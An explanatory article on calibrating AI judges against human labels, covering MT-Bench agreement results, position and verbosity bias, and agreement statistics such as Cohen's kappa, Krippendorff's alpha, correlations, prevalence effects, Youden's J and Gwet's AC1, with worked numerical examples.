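# Calibrating an AI judge against human labels: agreement statistics, position and verbosity bias, and anonymised grading

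## What an AI judge is and what it means to calibrate one

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of other models in place of a person. It receives a question, one or more answers and instructions, and returns a verdict, such as a score, a pass or fail, or the letter of the better answer. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for "large language model". Developers use it to rank chatbots, compare versions of their own model and sort good training data from bad.

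People use AI judges mostly to save money. A short program can check a multiple-choice answer, but not a travel blog post or an explanation of inflation. The older automatic metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how far a text's wording overlaps with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that this works badly for stories and instructions, where a good answer may use few of the expected words. People can grade such answers, but they are slow and have to be paid. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their graders $20 for every 20 questions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges in five weeks. At a similar rate, that many human verdicts would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

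An AI judge's verdict is useful only if it resembles the one a person would have given. The verdict alone doesn't show whether it does, so someone has to check it against human verdicts.

### The forms judging takes

In pointwise judging, the judge grades one answer at a time, often with a number. The two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, scored each response from 0 to 100 under a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubric covered correctness, instruction following, relevance and completeness, clarity, and writing constraints, with an anchor for each band of about twenty points. Pass/fail judging is pointwise judging with only two grades, and it suits questions with a definite answer. The grader prompt in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), for example, tells the judge to accept a short answer only if it means the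 same as the known correct one.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Many prompts allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones.

Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise judging scales badly as the number of models grows. Six models make 15 pairs, and 60 models make 1,770. Pointwise grading needs only one call per answer, but it can miss a small difference between two answers, and its scores may shift when another model replaces the judge.

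Either form can include a reference answer, meaning a solution for the judge to compare with. A minimal pass/fail prompt with a reference might look like this:

> Grade the answer to this maths problem. Problem: someone buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. What is the total? Reference: $280. Answer to grade: $295. Reply PASS if the two totals match and FAIL if they differ, and give your reason in one sentence.

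A judge that follows the instructions would return something like:

> FAIL. The answer gives $295, but the reference total is $280.

GPT-4 misjudged a pairwise version of this problem when Zheng and colleagues gave it no reference answer. The two candidate answers were $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. When asked to solve the problem without seeing the candidates, it got the correct total of $280, so the wrong answer in the prompt had apparently misled it. On ten maths questions, each judged in both answer orders, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had produced beforehand without seeing the candidates.

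### The MT-Bench study of 2023

Norman and colleagues trace the practice of AI judging to this same 2023 study, whose main question was whether a strong model's preferences match people's.

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three smaller open models. AI judges compared all the pairs of answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students. Each person judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. The team also ran Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two unnamed models, and sampled another 3,000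 votes from it.

Their measure was percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. For the first question of each pair, with GPT-4 judging pairwise, they found:

| | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 85% | 66% |
| Two humans | 81% | 63% |
| Two random raters | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and that became the famous result. But the left-hand column excludes every tied vote, and GPT-4's verdict also counted as a tie if it changed when the two answers were swapped. The 85% therefore covers only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons in which neither GPT-4's verdict nor the human's counted as a tie.

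The human figure is also low partly because of how agreement is counted, as the team explain in their appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that sides with the majority can therefore beat the human-human figure without judging any better than the humans. When the team instead compared everyone with the majority vote, again without ties, individual humans reached 90% and GPT-4 stayed at 85%. None of these percentages is corrected for agreement by chance.

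Some of the human votes were also open to change. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the team showed them its explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

The study named three biases. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. When two very similar answers swapped places, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour a longer answer more than its content warrants. Padding a list with reworded copies of its own items fooled two of the three judges in 91% of trials each. The third, which the study called self-enhancement bias and which is now more often called self-preference, is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans gave it, but the team thought they had too little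 data to tell whether this was a real bias. These results are for models from early 2023, and later sections cover current ones.

### Calibrating a judge against human labels

A human label is a person's verdict on an item the judge also graded. Calibrating a judge means measuring how its verdicts differ from the human labels, and then adjusting either the judge or the reported score. This requires a calibration set, a batch of items with both a human label and a judge verdict.

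Suppose a calibration set holds 200 answers, of which humans accept 100 and reject 100. The judge accepts 90 of the first group and 30 of the second. (The numbers are invented, and later sections reuse them.)

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Humans reject | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of human-accepted answers that the judge also accepts, here 90/100 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of human-rejected answers that the judge also rejects, here 70/100 = 0.70. The judge also accepts 30 answers that the humans rejected, so it accepts 120 in total where the humans accepted 100. A model with a 50% pass rate under human grading therefore gets 60% from the judge.

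In a real evaluation, most answers have only the judge's verdict, because the judge is used to save people the work of grading. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a smaller, human-labelled calibration set, then uses them to correct the score on the remaining answers.

"Good" and "bad" here mean only what the humans accepted and rejected. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the annotators make mistakes, a sensitivity of 0.90 is a rate of agreement with them, not with the truth. One can correct for this if the annotators' error rates are known and the judge's errors are independent of theirs given the true answer. This is a strong assumption, since a fluent wrong answer may well fool both.

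Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to mean how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A judge is calibrated in this sense if, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that current judges state much more confidence than their accuracy supports. With trustworthy confidence figures, a developer could let a cheap judge settle the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) is aimed at this use.

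But a judge can pass that test and still need correcting. The judge in the table matches the humans on 160 of 200 answers, so if it attached 80% confidence to every verdict, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated. It would still give a score of 60% to a model that should get 50%. Below, calibration means the comparison with human labels.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when rerun on the same item, and valid if that verdict is correct. Testing reliability requires no human labels, so people may be tempted to skip testing validity.

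Some judges give different verdicts when the same prompt is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changed their pairwise verdict in about 14% of repeats at temperature 1.0, a setting that leaves a fair amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. Other judges are very consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 gave identical scores across three runs to 94% of the items, but agreement between the paper's two judges still fell just below the conventional threshold.

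A judge can be almost perfectly consistent across runs and still make the same mistakes each time. Norman and colleagues measured Qwen 3 8B's agreement with itself across runs at 0.992, where 1 is perfect. But when they showed it every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas a judge without position bias would have done so 50% of the time. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore checks a judge's consistency first, and compares the judge with humans only if the judge passes.

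Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge must also change its verdict when the thing under test changes. Tests of steadiness cannot check this, because even a thermometer stuck at one reading would pass them. They made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits altered how much a claim covered or how firmly it was put, for instance by deleting a hedge, and human annotators confirmed that these changed the correct verdict. Other edits changed only the style. The seven judges they tested correctly kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the stylistic edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the correct verdict.

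Validity can also fail when researchers ask the judge the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) aimed to count false assertions by AI agents working in a team. Its judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the problem under the same scoring, so a better model would not have fixed it.

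Unreliability produces random error, which shrinks as one averages over more runs, while bias produces systematic error, which has the same direction on every run and so remains after averaging. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score student essays several times, including 977 Brazilian essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All the judges correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on the same essays. Averaging repeated calls made each judge's score steadier but no closer to the human one. Adjusting the judges to a sample of human-scored essays did help, and 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that could be removed. In the worst case, this adjustment cut the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%.

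The direction of the errors also matters when agreement is the same. A judge that wrongly rejected 20 of the 200 answers in the table and wrongly accepted another 20 would match the humans on 160, exactly as the first judge does, but it would report the correct 50%, because its mistakes cancel out. (They cancel only because half the answers deserve a pass.)

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, reports a similar comparison. One of its authors labelled 504 answers without seeing the verdicts of two AI judges. After weighting, the judges agreed with the human at similar rates, DeepSeek on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. When they disagreed with the human, DeepSeek tended to reject answers and Claude tended to accept them. Switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised the scores of the models being graded by four to fifteen points.

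## Measuring agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement, which the MT-Bench study used, is the simplest way to compare a judge with a human. In the example of 200 answers, the judge matched the humans on 160, so percent agreement is 80%.

Two raters who never look at the answers will still agree some of the time. If both toss a coin to accept or reject each answer, they will match on about half. If they pick at random among three labels, they will match on about a third. The random raters' figures in the MT-Bench table come from this arithmetic. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio argue against comparing percent agreement across studies, because chance agreement is higher when there are fewer labels or when one label is much more common than the rest.

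### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). He imagined that each rater keeps their usual label frequencies but hands out the labels without looking at the items. In the example, the humans accept 50% of the answers and the judge accepts 60%. If they worked blind, both would accept an answer 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time, and both would reject it 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the two raters actually filled:

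kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Blind labelling would produce 100 matches. The judge got 60 of the other 100 possible matches, which it could get only by grading the answers as the humans did.

Kappa is 1 when two raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

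Kappa's "chance" agreement is an assumption, since nobody thinks the judge is really guessing, and other coefficients make different assumptions. Scott's pi (1955) assumes that both raters guess using the same pooled label frequencies, while S assumes that they guess every label equally often. For the 200 answers, the choice of coefficient hardly matters, since kappa and S are both 0.60 and pi is 0.596. It matters more in an example from Artstein and Poesio, where two people agree on 70 of 100 labels, giving 0.40 for S, 0.35 for kappa and 0.34 for pi. The random baseline in the MT-Bench table uses the same assumption as S. Correcting for this baseline turns GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans into 0.70, and its 66% agreement with ties counted into 0.49.

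### Partial credit for near misses

Kappa counts all disagreements equally. That's fine for accept/reject labels, but on a scale from 1 to 5, a judge that gives a 4 where the human gave a 5 has made a smaller mistake than one that gives a 1. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version with partial credit, in which the researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts.

Suppose two judges grade the same 100 answers from 1 to 3. (These numbers are invented too.)

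| Human grade | A gives 1 | A gives 2 | A gives 3 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Both judges match the human on 70 answers and have an expected agreement of 0.34, so their ordinary kappas are the same. But Judge A's 30 errors are all one grade off, while Judge B's are all two grades off.

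Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty per answer to the average penalty expected by chance. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two grades an answer received. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that distance.

With quadratic weights, Judge A's 30 errors each carry a penalty of 1, which averages 0.30 per answer. Blind labelling would produce 48 errors of one grade, with a penalty of 1 each, and 18 errors of two grades, with a penalty of 4 each. That averages 1.20 per answer, so Judge A's weighted kappa is 1 − 0.30/1.20 = 0.75. Judge B's 30 errors each carry a penalty of 4, which also averages 1.20. Judge B therefore does no better than blind labelling, and its weighted kappa is zero.

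| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Judge B scores zero even though it recognises every middling answer, because it can't tell the best answers from the worst, and quadratic weights penalise that error heavily.

The choice of weights also changes results on real data. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tested the extraction of legal reasoning from court judgments. Its kappa for the ratings of legal language was 0.64 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the weights.

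### More than two raters, and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both labelled every item. Labelling projects are often messier: five people share the work, most items get two or three labels, and somebody skips a batch. Krippendorff's alpha copes with this because it compares pairs of labels, whoever gave them. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as:

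alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha compares the observed disagreement between labels on the same item with the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the running example, the judge and the humans together gave 400 labels, 220 accepts and 180 rejects. Two labels drawn from that pool differ 49.6% of the time, but the judge and the humans differ on only 20% of the answers. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.496 = 0.597, almost the same as kappa.

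An item with three labels supplies three pairs. If one rater skips it, the other two labels supply one pair. An item with a single label supplies none, so it drops out of the calculation.

Alpha can also give partial credit for near agreement. Unordered labels either match or differ. For numerical scores, a common measure of disagreement is the squared difference, which the R package *krippendorffsalpha* implements. An ordinal version uses the order of the grades without assuming that they are evenly spaced.

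Fleiss' kappa is a simpler alternative for several raters when the labels have no order and every item has the same number of ratings. It takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each item (one pair in three if the votes are accept, accept and reject), averages this share over the items, and corrects for chance using the pooled label frequencies. Artstein and Poesio note that this pooling makes it a generalisation of Scott's pi, despite its name.

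Fleiss' kappa treats any two different grades as complete disagreement, even when they are adjacent on an ordered scale. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people graded a university-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Fleiss' kappa was lower than the ordinal alpha on both criteria, which the paper attributes to kappa's lack of partial credit, since the raters often split between 1 and 2 on correctness. For pass/fail labels, the choice between the two coefficients is unimportant. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show that they then differ only by a tiny correction for sample size, and recommend reporting just one.

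Researchers also use these coefficients to compare AI judges with each other. *RECOM* (2026), for example, reports an ordinal alpha of 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for faithfulness among three judges that scored the same 10,000 items. Such figures don't show that the judges agree with people, because, as Artstein and Poesio warn, two observers who agree may simply share a prejudice.

### Agreement and correlation

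Gu and colleagues list Cohen's kappa among the "correlation metrics", alongside Spearman's correlation. The two measure different things, as a judge that always scores one point above the human shows:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Fourth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The scores in this example follow one exactly, so the correlation is 1. But the judge never gives the same score as the human, so percent agreement is zero and ordinary kappa is −0.23. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71 because the judge's scores are always close to the human's. Two other common correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's tau, use only the order of the scores. Spearman's is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, and Kendall's tau is based on how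 often both raters score the same answer in a pair higher. Both are also 1 here.

The extra point doesn't matter if the developer only wants to find the best of several models. Adding a point to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so correlation is the right measure. People who build benchmarks also compare rankings when they check a new benchmark against an established one. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, an analysis of more than 40 benchmarks, gives Spearman's correlation as a typical measure for this. But the shift has to be the same for every model, because a judge that adds a point for only one model may rank that model too high.

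The extra point matters a lot when the aim is to find what share of answers pass. With a pass mark of 3, the human above passes two answers of four and the judge passes three. A judge used to measure a pass rate therefore needs to agree with humans at the pass mark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses correlations because its users want to rank systems, and Cohen's kappa for the pass/fail line. It also reports the average size of the judge's errors, since a judge that is too strict by a constant amount can still have a high correlation. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, adds the average of judge score minus human score, which shows whether the judge is too generous or too harsh.

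Kappa alone can't show whether a judge is too generous. The judge in the running example is too generous and has a kappa of 0.60, but so does the judge described earlier whose wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise researchers to publish the full table of counts alongside any coefficient. Readers can also use that table to calculate the sensitivity and specificity that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses to correct the pass rate.

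Comparing correlation with agreement also helps show how raters differ. If correlation is high and agreement is low, the raters probably rank the answers similarly but differ in strictness, which a simple adjustment may fix. If both are low, they disagree about which answers are better. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found the second pattern among three AI judges. Alpha was 0.42 on its worst metric, and Spearman's correlation was almost identical to alpha across the metrics. If the judges had differed mainly in strictness, alpha would have been lower than the correlation.

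In practice, researchers often choose an agreement statistic based on the format of the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and describes kappa as common for categories and ordered ratings, and Pearson's or Spearman's correlation as common for continuous scores. Score format is a reasonable starting point, but a developer can use the same scores to rank models or to compute a pass rate, and each use needs its own check.

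### From correlation to kappa in Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) built a two-step test around this distinction. Fifty-four models scored 1,994 answers by comparing each with a reference answer. The answers came from systems that generate text from retrieved documents. Three people also scored every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1.

In the first step, a judge's scores had to reach a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges did. In the second, the team computed Cohen's kappa between the judge and each human rater, and checked whether it was about as high as the kappa between human raters, which averaged 0.801. Only 27 judges passed both steps. GPT-4o, for example, passed the first with a correlation of 0.818 but failed the second with a kappa of 0.728.

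The team justify the second step with a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. They're right in principle, but none of the 54 judges they tested shows this pattern. A correlation cutoff of 0.825 would have picked the same 27 judges, since the lowest correlation among those that passed is 0.826 and the highest among the nine that dropped out at the second step is 0.823.

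So the study has no example of a judge that fails on kappa but would pass a stricter correlation test. Perhaps the task left little room for a judge to score consistently too high or too low, since the scale had only three points and every answer came with a reference. On a ten-point scale for writing quality, the scores of harsh and lenient judges could differ much more.

### Five names for one number

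Rao and Callison-Burch show that, with only two labels, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau (in its usual form, which corrects for ties), the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal.

Start with Pearson. If an accept counts as 1 and a reject as 0, its formula reduces to one that uses only the four counts in the table and their totals. For the 200 answers:

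phi = (90 × 70 − 10 × 30) / √(100 × 100 × 120 × 80) = 6,000 / 9,798 = 0.612

Statisticians call this phi, and machine-learning researchers usually call it the Matthews correlation coefficient.

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of the labels themselves. The 100 answers that the humans rejected tie for the first 100 places, so each gets the average rank of 50.5, and the 100 they accepted each get 150.5. The judge's labels also turn into two ranks, 40.5 and 140.5. Each set of ranks is a stretched and shifted copy of the zeros and ones. Stretching and shifting don't change Pearson's correlation, so the result is again 0.612.

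Kendall's tau compares answers two at a time. There are 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs in which both raters accept one answer and both reject the other. In another 10 × 30 = 300 pairs, the raters favour opposite answers. The difference is 6,000, which is the numerator above, and correcting for ties gives the same denominator.

A paper that reports Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations of 0.61 for a pass/fail judge has therefore reported the same result three times. This mistake may not be common. In Rao and Callison-Burch's survey of 24 papers, those that reported several correlations mostly did so for graded scores, where the coefficients differ.

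Cohen's kappa is slightly different. It has the same numerator, doubled, over another denominator:

kappa = 12,000 / (100 × 80 + 120 × 100) = 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.60

Unless both are zero, kappa equals phi only when the judge and the humans accept the same share of answers. Otherwise, kappa is closer to zero. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest reading a gap between the two statistics as a sign that the acceptance rates have diverged, but the gap isn't very sensitive to that difference. Here the judge accepts 60% of the answers and the humans 50%, yet the gap is only 0.012. Comparing the two rates directly is easier.

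### When a rater declines to answer

Many judges may also reply that they can't assess an answer, and so may people. Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate the problem with 100 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

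There are three common ways to score this table, and each gives a different result:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Decisions counted | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave those decisions out | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

Leaving out abstentions measures how well the judge agrees with the human when both give a verdict. A judge can score higher on this measure by abstaining on hard cases, so a paper that uses it should also report coverage, the share of decisions that remain (here 70%). Counting an abstention as "not met" makes sense if the final score will give no credit for missing evidence, but it hides the difference between an abstention and a verdict that the answer failed. Keeping abstention as a third label tests whether the judge abstains on the same cases as the human.

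With three labels, the five correlations are generally no longer equal. Weighted kappa and the ordinal alpha also require deciding whether "cannot assess" lies halfway between the other two labels. If so, a disagreement involving "cannot assess" would be penalised less than a disagreement between the other two.

Ties in pairwise judging raise the same issue, as the gap between the two columns of the MT-Bench table showed.

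### How high is high enough?

Papers often translate kappa into words with a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

These bands are conventions. The judge in the running example has a kappa of 0.60, so its agreement is "moderate". If it had accepted one more of the answers that the humans accepted, its kappa would be 0.61 and its agreement "substantial", but one answer in 200 is no reason to trust it more. The band also depends on the choice of coefficient. Judge A, from the example with three grades, is moderate by ordinary kappa and substantial by either weighted version. Unequal label frequencies can also move a judge between bands even if its error rates stay the same.

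Other researchers use different thresholds. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold in computational linguistics, and *RECOM* requires an alpha of at least 0.80. The judge in the running example would meet neither.

Artstein and Poesio argue that how much agreement a study needs depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to discard the worst of ten prompts can use a judge that makes many errors, provided it makes them equally often on every prompt. A developer checking whether a medical chatbot passes 95% or 97% of its safety checks needs to know how often the judge wrongly accepts an unsafe answer, which the bands used to interpret kappa do not show.

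## Why the same judge can get very different agreement scores

A judge's agreement score depends on the answers in the test as well as on the judge. In the running example, humans accepted 100 answers out of 200. Suppose the developer now tests the same judge on a much better model, and humans accept 190 of its 200 answers. The judge still accepts 90% of the good answers and rejects 70% of the bad ones:

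| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 171 | 19 | 190 |
| Humans reject | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The judge and the humans now agree on 178 answers, so percent agreement has risen from 80% to 89%, while kappa has fallen from 0.60 to 0.34. Neither change is due to the judge, whose error rates are the same as before.

### The prevalence effect

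Prevalence is how common a label is. Percent agreement rises here because the judge is better at recognising good answers than bad ones, and there are now more good ones. If humans had accepted only 10 of the 200 answers, agreement would have fallen to 71%.

Kappa falls because expected agreement goes up. The humans accept 95% of the answers and the judge accepts 87%, so blind labelling would make them agree 83.3% of the time, almost always on an accept. That leaves little room for improvement:

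kappa = (0.89 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833) = 0.057 / 0.167 = 0.34

The numerator, which is the judge's lead over chance, equals 2 × p × (1 − p) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where p is the share of answers that humans accept. The last factor is 0.60 in both tests, but p × (1 − p) drops from 0.25 when p is 50% to 0.0475 when p is 95%. The lead therefore shrinks from 30 points to 5.7, because a test with few bad answers gives the judge few chances to do better than blind labelling.

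In the extreme case, one rater gives every item the same label. Observed agreement then equals expected agreement, so kappa is zero whatever the other rater does. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media. Most of the items the human annotators checked were correct, and in some subsets one annotator marked every item correct.

This can also happen by accident. RewardBench is a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Its standard loading code always puts that answer first, so the correct label is always "first". Norman and colleagues point out that every judge would then get a kappa of zero. After they shuffled the order, their 21 judges scored between 0.62 and 0.90.

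### Is a low kappa a flaw or a finding?

Many researchers treat the effect as a defect, often calling it the "kappa paradox". In *From Judgments to Issues*, two people rated the form of legal summaries. They gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but their kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell in one category. The paper used a different coefficient for that criterion.

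The statistician Kilem Gwet objects to how kappa estimates chance agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) explains his view that the formula uses all the ratings, as if raters had assigned every one at random. If most ratings are deliberate, this overstates how much agreement is due to luck. The paper also gives the reply of Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are much alike. On this view, a low kappa correctly reflects how little the subjects differ.

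An example from eye examinations shows why the reply has some merit. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who assessed 60 eyes to decide whether to approve animals for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, with 52 joint approvals and one joint refusal, but their kappa was only 0.18. When the paper rebalanced the data to 27 joint approvals and 26 joint refusals, agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

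The paper presents this as a demonstration of how prevalence affects kappa, but the examiners' performance also differs between the two datasets. In the original data, at least one examiner refused approval for eight eyes, and both refused only one of them. In the rebalanced data, both refused 26 of 33 such eyes. The original examiners' disagreement about refusals should worry anyone who cares about refusals, and it isn't visible in the 88% agreement figure.

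The same is true of the judge above. When humans accept half the answers, the judge rejects 80, of which humans rejected 70. When humans accept 95%, it rejects 26, of which humans rejected only seven. In the second case, a developer who discarded every answer the judge rejected would mostly be discarding good ones. The lower kappa therefore reflects how much less a single rejection can be trusted in this set of answers. But kappa depends on the label frequencies as well as the judge, so comparing kappas from two datasets with different label frequencies can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which judge is better.

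### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend two statistics that don't depend on prevalence. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Youden's J is their sum minus 1, and so contains the same information on a different scale:

balanced accuracy = (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80

J = 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, its balanced accuracy and Youden's J are the same whether humans accept 100 answers or 190. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50 and its J is zero. When humans accept exactly half the answers, J equals kappa.

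The main argument for J is that it measures how much of a real difference between two models remains in the judge's scores. The judge accepts 90% of good answers and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones, so a model with a true pass rate of x gets a measured pass rate of 0.90x + 0.30(1 − x). Two models with true pass rates of 50% and 60% therefore get 60% and 66%. The measured difference is six points instead of ten, which is the true difference multiplied by J (0.60).

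Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice with two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% contained one. The kappas below follow from their published counts:

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 76% | 57% |
| Harmless responses passed | 85% | 92% |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge D has the best percent agreement and kappa, but it misses 43% of the violations. Judge C has the best J. The team also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, where the best judge was the one that would best rank five models. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for percent agreement. The simulation did not include kappa.

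J isn't always the best guide even for comparing models, because it ignores random noise. In the paper's other example, one judge catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless responses, for a J of 0.225. A second judge catches only 20% of violations but never flags a harmless response, for a J of 0.20. The paper calls the judge with the higher J better. But suppose each judge grades 1,000 responses from a model with 20% violations and 1,000 from a model with 10%. The first judge should flag 7.0% and 4.75% of the responses, and the second 4% and 2%. The expected gaps are similar, at 2.25 and 2.0 percentage points, but false alarms make the first gap noisier. The first gap is 2.1 standard errors (the typical size of the random error) and the second is 2.6, so the second judge would detect the difference more reliably.

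J also gives the two kinds of error equal weight. A hospital that fears a missed danger more than a false alarm should look at sensitivity and specificity separately. J also requires treating one rater as the standard. Collot and colleagues reject kappa partly because they see no point in correcting for chance when the truth is known. That is reasonable when comparing a judge with a trusted set of labels. But when comparing two human annotators, neither of whom is the standard, J can take two different values depending on whose labels count as correct.

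In principle, J doesn't depend on prevalence, but the precision of its estimate does. The table above has only ten rejected answers, so a different verdict on one of them would change specificity, and therefore J, by 0.10.

### Gwet's AC1

Gwet's remedy, AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' acceptance rates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this estimate can never exceed 0.5. It is largest when labels are evenly split and falls as one label becomes dominant, whereas kappa's estimate rises.

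In the skewed example, q is 0.91, so AC1 puts chance agreement at 0.16 where kappa put it at 0.83:

AC1 = (0.89 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164) = 0.87

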